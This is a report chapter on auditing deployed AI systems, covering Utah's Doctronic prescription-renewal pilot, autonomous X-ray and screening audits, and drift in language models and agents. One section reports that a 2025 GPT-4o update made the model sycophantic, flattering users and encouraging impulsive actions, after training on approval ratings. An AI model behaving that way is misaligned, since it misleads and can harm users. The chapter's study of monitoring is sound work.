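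Hiding the predictions from clinicians can avoid the distortion. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) describes *silent deployment*, in which a system runs on incoming cases but clinicians can't see its output. Its predictions then can't affect care, so the outcomes are a fair test of them. This protection ends once clinicians can see the output, and it is only partial if another system is already giving warnings about the same patients. In the study of Epic's second version, the hospitals kept the first version running silently for comparison, but alerts from the second could still change the outcomes used to judge both.

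After launch, a hospital could withhold warnings from a random group of patients, but that is hard to justify if the warnings save lives. Alternatively, independent experts could review a random sample of cases using only the information available when the system made its prediction. The treatment would not affect their judgements, but the experts could still make mistakes.

### From advice to autonomous action

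Kopanitsa's four systems and Epic's tools all advise people, so the findings apply only in part to systems that act alone. Autonomous systems also have missing inputs, and their calibration can drift too. But a doctor who sees that a blood result is missing can disregard the risk score, while an autonomous system acts on the score unless someone has programmed it to stop. Doctors also ignore some warnings, which limits how much an advisory system's predictions alter the recorded outcomes.

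When a system acts on every prediction, it can prevent the outcome that would show whether the prediction was right. For example, if a system blocks suspicious payments on its own, the company doesn't learn whether a blocked payment was honest. To find out, the company can have an investigator examine a random sample of blocked payments, or let a few small ones through at random and see what happens. The invoice system doesn't have this problem, because the code it posts has no effect on which code is correct. The monthly audit can therefore measure its accuracy directly, without waiting for an outcome.

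## Checks on systems that act without human approval: prescriptions, X-rays and eye screening

Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals is a detailed example of checks on a medical system meant to act alone, because the state has published the contract, a summary of early results and its correspondence with critics.

### The Utah prescription pilot

Doctronic, a US telehealth company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with records of dispensed medicines from a service called Surescripts, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled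 substance.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Doctronic and two state agencies signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. The agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients in the signed text; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Consistent safety, and the state's approval |
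| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the system has issued it | A judgement that the system was safe in phases one and two |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | None |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, once physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group. The signed text set the requirement at 250 patients, but the state later changed it. Published accounts disagree on the unit. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

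The change makes the evidence stronger. Under the old rule, prescriptions for common blood-pressure tablets could have made up most of the 250 cases, and blood thinners could have left phase one with hardly any review. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so if each class counts as a group, physicians must review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave phase one.

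Accounts also differ on phase two. The contract requires physicians to review every renewal for the 1,000 patients, and the state's published list of contract changes doesn't include a lower share, so the correct figure is 100%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but a 10% sample matches phase three.

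The contract's benchmarks include the share of requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how quickly patients get their renewals. Only the agreement rate concerns whether the decisions were right, and the approval rate would go up if the system approved everything. The contract sets no pass mark for any benchmark, so officials have to decide what is good enough after they have seen the results.

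The contract also sets no accuracy level below which the system would be suspended, and it doesn't describe a return from phase two to phase one. Either side can end the contract at any time for any reason. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the contract becomes void if the plan is inadequate.

Utah's newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment, including Nolla Health's acne service, have firmer terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to the next stage only if the physicians and the system agree in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed none of the conditions that must block a prescription. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and return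 to full physician review.

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months into its partnership with Utah, according to Fierce Healthcare. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's pilots on 9 October 2026. Its agreement runs until October 2026, and the state would have to approve any extension. The results published in May 2026 all come from phase one, when a physician approved every prescription renewal before the pharmacy received it.

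### Why 99.2% and 91% do not show a decline

When Doctronic applied to the state, it cited a study of its own system on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. In the first five months in Utah, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that accuracy fell.

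| | Company study | First five months in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose an urgent complaint and plan treatment | Decide whether to renew an existing prescription |
| Patients | People who sought urgent care by telehealth | People in Utah who chose to renew through the service |
| Cases counted | All 500 | Only requests for which the system recommended renewal |
| Standard | The clinician's own treatment plan | A physician's verdict on the system's recommendation |
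| Result | 99.2% | 91% |

The difference in task is enough to rule out comparing urgent-care plans with prescription renewals. An urgent-care plan can match even when the diagnosis is wrong, since rest and fluids suit many illnesses, and this may be why plans matched so much more often than diagnoses. A renewal depends on details such as a recent blood test. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9% of cases the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Such a request doesn't mean the renewal was wrong.

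The patients differ too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) identifies an unknown self-selection bias among people who use the service. They may be healthier than other patients with the same prescriptions, or they may have no regular doctor and unmonitored conditions.

The 91% also excludes the 28% of requests that the system referred to a physician without recommending renewal. Physicians judged 69% of these referrals correct and the other 31% overcautious. The first physician therefore agreed with the system on 85% of all requests (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%). The state welcomed the system's caution. An unnecessary referral does waste a physician's time, but an unsuitable renewal can harm the patient.

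Phase one is in effect the validation study for renewals, because it is the first measurement on the right task and patients. To tell whether performance has declined, the state should compare phases two and three with phase one, using the same definition of agreement.

That definition has to cover the second opinions. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91. A second physician reviewed the other nine and approved about six, so at least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

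The 97% is a fair estimate if the first physician hardly ever approved a renewal by mistake. But the second physician reviewed only the disputed cases, which could raise the figure but not lower it. If four of the 91 approved renewals were unsuitable, the true share of appropriate renewals would be 93%, and the review would not have shown it. Doctronic could find such mistakes by also sending a random share of approved renewals to the second physician, without revealing the first physician's decision.

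The choice between these figures could determine whether a system advances. If Doctronic had to meet the 95% standard of the newer pilots, it would fail if judged by the first physician's verdict but pass if judged by the combined one. Fierce Healthcare adds that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The overcautious referrals made up about 9% of all requests (0.28 × 31%). If the system started approving them, the phase-one results would apply to an older version that left those cases to physicians. The company should measure agreement on those cases separately before it lets the system renew those prescriptions alone.

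### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need to change, side effects may have appeared or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

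The state refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026). Officials said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to look at the data with them.

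The reply is a good answer to whether patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't settle whether phase one can justify phase three. The reviewing physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated, but the patient doesn't mention it and it isn't in the pharmacy record, the system recommends renewal and the physician approves, so they agree on the wrong decision.

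The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged this gap in its memorandum two weeks later. A full medical record can contain laboratory trends, new diagnoses and notes from a specialist who stopped a medicine, while a dispensing record shows only which medicines the patient collected. The office also noted that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often renew prescriptions with no more information than Doctronic has. That is a reasonable defence of using the service in place of those channels, but agreement based on incomplete information still doesn't measure accuracy.

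The memorandum recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records or offer them a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason if they decline both. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital. Independent physicians could review a random sample of cases using the patients' full records to learn how often missing information leads to a wrong renewal. Some patients will refuse access, so the physicians should also check whether those patients differ from the rest.

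Deception causes a similar problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, mentions that outside testers found weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. A physician who reads a patient's false answers may approve the same renewal the system did.

### Agreement is not accuracy

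Reviewers make mistakes even when they have all the information. Suppose the system and the reviewer each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 97% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.1% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of cases, and they agree in those cases too, because there is only one wrong answer. In total, they agree in about 94% of cases, although each is 97% accurate.

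| System's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy | Agreement, if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 100% | 97% |
| 97% | 97% | 94% |
| 92% | 97% | 89% |
| 97% | 90% | 88% |

The last two rows show that a good system with a careless reviewer can have a lower agreement rate than a worse system with a good reviewer. The invoice company would have this problem if only one accountant coded each invoice in the audit sample. If the system was still 97% accurate, its measured accuracy would be about 94%, below the 95% floor, and the company might demote it because of the accountants' mistakes.

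If the system and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, agreement is too high instead. In the extreme case, they are wrong about exactly the same 3% of cases and agree on everything. The same pair of accuracies could therefore produce an agreement rate of 94% or 100%, and the company can't tell which situation it is in from the rate alone.

*Blind second review* reduces both problems. Two accountants code each audited invoice separately, without seeing each other's code or the system's. If they disagree, a third accountant decides without knowing who chose which code. If the three accountants work independently and each is 97% accurate on a yes-or-no task, the final answer is right 99.7% of the time. The audit would then measure a 97% accurate system at about 96.8%, which is close enough for most decisions.

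Using three accountants only about doubles the work, because the third just settles disagreements. For 200 invoices, the first two do 400 codings and the third does about twelve, for a total of about 412 instead of 200. If this is too much work to do every month, the company can have a second accountant code a random quarter of the sample and use the disagreements to estimate how accurate the accountants are.

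Adjudication can't correct mistakes that all the reviewers share. If the coding manual is wrong or out of date, three careful accountants will agree on the wrong code. The company should also track how often the accountants disagree. A rise from 6% to 10% may mean that the manual doesn't cover a new kind of purchase, in which case the system's measured accuracy will fall even though no one can say what the right code is.

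The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, claims that physicians agree with Doctronic's system as often as they agree with each other. That would be strong evidence if two physicians had independently reviewed the same random cases. The disputed renewals can't provide this evidence, because they were sent to a second physician for being contentious. The second physician mostly sided with the system on those cases, so the two physicians agreed only about a third of the time.

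### When a low correction rate means an inattentive reviewer

While people still approve every case, the correction rate depends on their attention as well as the system's accuracy. Suppose the invoice system's accuracy has fallen to 94%, and a tired accountant checks only half the invoices and accepts the rest. The accountant finds half of the 6% that are wrong, so the correction rate is 3%, the same rate the company would expect from a careful reviewer and a 97% accurate system.

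Reviewers may lose attention after months in which nearly every proposal was right, because checking the next one feels like wasted effort. Time pressure makes this worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy observes that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often approves refill requests from a queue with little individual review. If physicians in phase one worked the same way, they would agree with almost anything plausible. They questioned 9% of the recommendations, which is some evidence against this but doesn't show how many problems they missed.

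A high correction rate can also be misleading, because reviewers may change correct answers out of personal preference or ask for more information to be safe. In the Utah results, the second physician thought most of the first physician's requests for information were unnecessary. Adjudicating a sample of corrections would show how many fixed a real mistake.

*Seeded test cases* measure a reviewer's attention directly. The invoice company could add 20 invoices a month to the accountants' queue, each with a known correct code and a plausible wrong one proposed by the system. If the accountants correct 12 of the 20, they catch about 60% of errors. With a correction rate of 3%, the estimated true error rate is then 3% ÷ 0.60 = 5%, assuming all their corrections were justified.

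With only 20 seeded cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the true error rate could be between 4% and 8%. The company can pool several months of seeded cases to narrow the range, or use them only to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

The test cases also have to resemble the system's real mistakes. If the seeded errors are obvious, such as a box of pens coded as a vehicle, accountants will catch them all and still miss the subtle ones. If reviewers can recognise test cases by their dates or supplier names, they will be careful only with those. Past errors with the details changed make good test cases. The company has to intercept the cases before they have any effect, which matters most in medicine, where a test prescription that a reviewer misses must never reach a pharmacy.

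Seeded cases don't measure the accuracy of the system, because the company chose the errors itself.

### Why complaints and escalated cases are not enough

After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. The lack of reports is good news, but it is weak evidence of accuracy and will remain so in later phases. A patient who wrongly fails to get a renewal will notice at once and may complain, but one who gets a renewal that a doctor should have stopped has little reason to, having received what they asked for. If harm follows months later, another clinic may treat it without connecting it to the renewal.

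Complaints are therefore more likely to reveal excessive caution than excessive approval, so a company that adjusted its system only in response to complaints would make it more permissive. Complaints are still worth reading, because a single serious one can reveal a problem that a small random sample would miss. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain and whether patients know that an AI system made the decision.

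Escalated cases, like flagged invoices, don't include the mistakes the system makes when its confidence is high. At the rates seen in Utah, the system would pass 280 of 1,000 renewal requests to physicians and recommend the other 720. Suppose 3% of the recommended renewals, or about 22, are unsuitable. Reviewing all 280 escalated cases would find none of them, while a random 10% sample of the 720 would contain about two. Pharmacists may find a few others, but only those that look wrong on the prescription.

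The contract provides for a "structured sampling approach" in phase three, alongside a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing told the licensing board that the sampling would be random. It has to be random, and someone other than the company's operational staff should draw the sample after the decisions are final. If staff choose the cases, they may pick complete and tidy ones. If the system treats the sampled cases differently, for example because they were marked for review in advance, the results won't apply to the rest.

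A percentage is also a poor guide to how much an audit can detect. If a medication group has 200 renewals a month, a 5% to 10% sample is only 10 to 20 cases. With a 3% error rate, most monthly samples would contain no errors. The state would do better to require a minimum number of reviewed cases in each group, based on the size of the decline it wants to detect. The contract also requires Doctronic to use a language model to review every patient conversation. If physicians' verdicts on the random sample are used to correct for that model's mistakes, its reviews could make the error-rate estimate more precise, as in prediction-powered monitoring.

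### X-rays that no radiologist reads

In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, the British radiologists and researchers Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose random audits for a system that would report normal chest X-rays on its own. Radiologists would report a random selection of the X-rays that the system called normal. Hospitals usually check quality by comparing reports and discussing discrepancies, they explain, but once no radiologist reports the X-ray, there is no second report to compare. They don't want to rely on reports of harm, because staff seldom report incidents with medical devices.

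This remains a proposal. British regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, so hospitals there are not yet allowed to use such a system alone. In the European Union, the company Oxipit has approval for a system that autonomously reports X-rays that show no abnormalities.

The audit works well because radiologists still read every X-ray that the system flags. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 4,000 show an abnormality. The system flags 99% of the abnormal X-rays and clears half of the normal ones. These rates are realistic, since Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%.

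| | System calls it normal | System flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Abnormal X-rays | 40 | 3,960 |
| Who reads them | Nobody, except for the audit sample | Radiologists |

Of the 3,040 X-rays that the system calls normal, 1.3% are abnormal, so an audit of 200 of them would find two or three. Multiplying that rate by 3,040 gives an estimate of 40 abnormalities that the system missed, and the radiologists' readings show that it caught 3,960. The hospital can therefore estimate the sensitivity as 3,960 ÷ 4,000 = 99% without rereading all 10,000 X-rays. If sensitivity dropped to 97%, the system would miss 120 abnormalities, and an audit of the same size would find about eight.

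With so few missed cases, disagreement among radiologists can distort the result badly. Nash and colleagues stress that a normal chest X-ray has no standard definition. One radiologist may ignore an old scar that another reports. If auditors see an abnormality in 2% of the truly normal X-rays, they add 60 false findings to the 40 real ones among the 3,040. The estimated miss rate rises from 1.3% to 3.3%, and the system seems to have a sensitivity of 97.5%. The hospital needs to agree on a definition before it starts, have a second radiologist review every apparent miss, and count missed cancers separately from missed scars.

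The auditing radiologists should also not know that the system called an X-ray normal, since that could make them less likely to look for something subtle. The hospital can mix the audit sample into their ordinary work without a label. This would also help them keep their sense of what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will lose it, and suggest giving them some randomly chosen normal ones for that reason alone.

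An accurate reading of the image can still lead to a wrong decision about the patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. An audit that gives radiologists only the image would count a normal report as correct. The auditors also need the clinical request to find such cases.

### Eye screening in India and skin lesions in England

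Google has run a random audit of this kind on its system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (JAMA Network Open). By then the system had screened about 600,000 patients. The researchers drew roughly 1% of patients at random from 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023, and US ophthalmologists graded the photographs and adjudicated disagreements.

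Of 4,537 photographs, 3,941 were clear enough to grade, and 146 of those showed severe or proliferative disease. The system recognised 97.0% of these cases at the right level of severity (95% interval 92.6% to 99.2%), and its specificity was 96.4%. It classed the rest as moderate, which still led to a referral, so all 146 were referred to a specialist. A monitoring plan should specify in advance whether it will track the share of severe cases recognised or the share referred.

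An earlier validation study, *Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy in India* (2019), found a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 92.2% at Aravind Eye Hospital, which also runs the sites in the later audit. The rise to 97.0% doesn't show that the system improved, because the earlier study also counted moderate disease, which is harder to distinguish from mild disease. The audit shows high accuracy for severe disease after deployment, but a test for decline would have to apply the same severity threshold to both sets of photographs.

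The audit also combines 55 months into one figure, so the average could hide a drop in sensitivity in the last year. Separate figures for each year would have wide margins of error, because the audit includes only 146 severe cases, fewer than three a month. To detect such a drop, an eye hospital could oversample photographs that the system graded as moderate or worse, include a random sample of the rest, and reweight the results.

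Skin Analytics, a British company, has published results for DERM, a system that assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports how DERM performed at two English hospitals from July 2021 to October 2022. It recognised 95% to 100% of melanomas and 96% to 98% of all skin cancers, depending on the hospital and the version of the system. The researchers considered this in line with DERM's sensitivity targets and with studies done before its approval.

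These figures cover 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, but the hospitals saw 14,500 cases. If the system tends to call a lesion harmless when doctors also see no reason to investigate it, missed cancers will be more common among the lesions without a confirmed outcome. Hospitals could test this directly by having a dermatologist examine a random sample of the lesions that the system would discharge, then following them up later.

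DERM also changed during the study. The older version correctly cleared 41% to 49% of harmless lesions, and the newer one cleared 70% to 73%. An average would have described neither version. The study reported them separately, so a hospital using the newer version can compare its own audits with that version's results.

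## Case reports from language models and agents

Skin Analytics knew when it had replaced one version of DERM with another, but a company that rents a large language model may not know when its system changes, because the provider can alter the model or the servers that run it without telling customers. The company also changes the system whenever it edits the prompt (the written instructions the model receives with each case) or connects a new tool, such as a search of purchase orders.

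An unchanged model can also give different outputs for the same input. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same survey questions twice, and 2.8% of its answers differed, compared with 7.0% for a later version. A different answer to a repeated question is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, often many for one task. Suppose the invoice company uses an agent that takes 20 steps to read each invoice, find the purchase order, ask the supplier for missing details, post the code and schedule the payment. If each step is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake spoils the task, the agent completes about 82% of tasks correctly (0.99²⁰). It would need 99.85% accuracy per step to complete 97% correctly. If accuracy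 per step then slipped to 99.7%, it would complete 94% correctly, which is below the floor.

Mistakes are rarely independent in practice. A misread supplier name can spoil several later steps of the same task, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer tasks. An agent also sometimes notices a mistake and repairs it. Both effects raise the share of correct tasks above 82%. The company should therefore audit finished tasks and use the records of individual steps to find where a task went wrong.

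### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The researchers had prompted the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with answers about 640 characters long, but in June it usually gave only the final answer.

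The first version of the study reported a much larger fall. According to Gizmodo, GPT-4 went from answering nearly every prime-number question correctly to answering 2.4% correctly. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that version, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The critics also tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 was bad at the task in both months, because it almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June.

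The revised test includes 500 composite numbers, which Chen and colleagues drew at random. About two-thirds of such numbers end in an even digit or a 5. Labeling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors to prevent this shortcut. GPT-4's score did fall 33 points on this test, but the fall may reflect the loss of a shortcut more than of an ability to identify primes.

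The share of GPT-4's answers to 50 programming problems that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%, so GPT-4's programming had improved.

A format change can still stop an autonomous system from working. If the invoice system starts answering "Account 6120" instead of "6120", the accounting software may reject every invoice. An engineer can fix that in minutes. Choosing the wrong account is a different problem, so the audit should record separately whether the account number was right and whether the software could use the answer.

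Average accuracy also doesn't show how many individual answers have changed. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8% of all answers may have gone from right to wrong while 4% went from wrong to right. A hospital that had learned which kinds of question the March version got wrong would have had to relearn this for the June version.

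### Faults in the servers that run Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in its infrastructure. One sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for very long inputs. Another occasionally inserted out-of-place characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes made servers discard the most probable next word.

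Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints revealed it, but engineers at first found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change in load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, but staff did not immediately connect the two.

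The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, average accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point, too little for an audit of 200 cases to detect. The share reached 16% in the worst hour. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some customers got many bad answers while others got none. A provider's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of the accuracy one customer gets, so the invoice company would still need its own audits.

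Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they could catch a routing fault.

### A GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that evaluations before launch generally looked good, and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of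 the positive results from users.

The user trial was a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the training signals. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are better. An invoice company would have the same problem if it trained its system on the codes that accountants accept and then monitored the system by their acceptance rate.

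By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so feedback arrived quickly. A system that posts invoices unattended would get little such feedback because it has hardly any users.

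OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers test some updates before launch and promised to announce small updates as well as large ones.

### Changes around the model in 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported another decline in quality in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the software around the model. The API, which gives developers direct access to the model, was unaffected.

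The earliest change reduced the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits. The company accepted that tradeoff in advance, then reversed the change when users objected. Because of a bug in the next change, once a session had been idle for an hour, the software deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn, so the agent no longer had a record of why it had taken its previous actions. The last change added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more detail, which made the model's code worse.

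Anthropic's evaluations and its employees' use of the product did not initially reproduce the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code review, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the word limit. Anthropic found its effect only by removing instructions line by line and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

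Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes the instructions, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the version the public uses. These cases give a rough idea of how long a fault can last at companies with large engineering teams.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; on all platforms by 18 September | 30 to 44 |
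| Claude: nonsensical characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: probable words discarded | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| GPT-4o: sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April | 5 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
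| Claude Code: word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The invoice system codes about 10,000 invoices in 30 days. Many of these faults would have started and ended between two monthly audits, so the company should spread its 200 audited invoices over the whole month and record the date the system coded each one.

Complaints can also increase without a major fault. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. A dedicated team spent a week on the problem and found no single large cause (OpenAI, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025). The team did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, and less accurate work after Codex had summarised a long conversation to free up space. Another bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more tools to Codex over time, which OpenAI advises against.

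### How accuracy can hold while reliability falls

An agent can become less dependable without becoming less accurate on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures that capture this. To measure *outcome consistency*, they run each task several times, calculate the share p of runs that succeed, and average this quantity over all tasks:

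(2p − 1)²

The score equals 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task on which it succeeds half the time. Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different scores.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of five successes in a row on a random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always succeeds on 80% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 80% | 1 | 80% |
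| Erratic: succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 0.36 | 33% |

The measure still depends partly on accuracy. The lowest possible score is 0.36 for an agent with 80% accuracy and 0.88 for one with 97% accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, as in the paper's experiments, the erratic agent would average about 0.49, because chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.

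*Robustness* is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers altered conditions by making some tool calls fail, changing the format of data, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. If an agent's accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when the instructions are reworded, its prompt robustness is 0.9.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning through several steps, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. Accuracy rose steadily on both over the period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

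Outcome consistency was low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failed tools and changed formats well, yet many did worse when the same request was reworded. In newer releases, the models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures.

These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each and only 26 of the τ-bench tasks, so they may not apply to other kinds of work. The researchers also turned off random sampling where the provider allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

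Suppose the invoice company's system always miscodes the same 3% of invoices, which come from three suppliers with confusing layouts. The company can send those suppliers' invoices to an accountant, and every code the system posts on its own will then be right. After a model update, the system has a 3% chance of miscoding any invoice. An audit of its answers to all invoices still shows 97% accuracy, but sending the three suppliers' invoices to an accountant now catches hardly any of the mistakes.

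The overall score in the monthly audit can't reveal this change, because the system codes each invoice only once. To detect it, the company could run a fixed set of invoices five times without posting the results. Before the update, 3% of the invoices would have at least one wrong code in five runs. After the update, about 14% would (1 − 0.97⁵).

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues regard predictable failures as easier to manage, because engineers can find them and put safeguards around them. But random failures can be reduced by repetition, if the company can run the system several times on each invoice. If mistakes are independent, taking the majority of three runs would raise the updated system's accuracy to 99.7%, as with the three accountants. This wouldn't help a system that always fails on the same invoices. An agent that issues refunds or sends messages can't act three times, so it would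 have to compare its plans before acting.

### When the grader changes

Measurement errors can be mistaken for errors by the system. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used only the other 26. The models' measured accuracy was significantly higher on these tasks than on all 50.

Many organisations use a second language model to grade outputs, since people can't read them all. That grader can drift for the same reasons as the system it grades. Suppose the invoice company's grader accepts 99% of correct codes and 20% of wrong ones. If the system's true accuracy is 97%, the grader passes 0.97 × 99% + 0.03 × 20% = 96.6% of invoices. The table shows what two updates to the grader could do.

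| Grader | Right codes accepted | Wrong codes accepted | System's true accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 20% | 97% | 96.6% |
| Stricter after an update | 97% | 10% | 97% | 94.4% |
| More lenient after an update | 99.5% | 50% | 94% | 96.5% |

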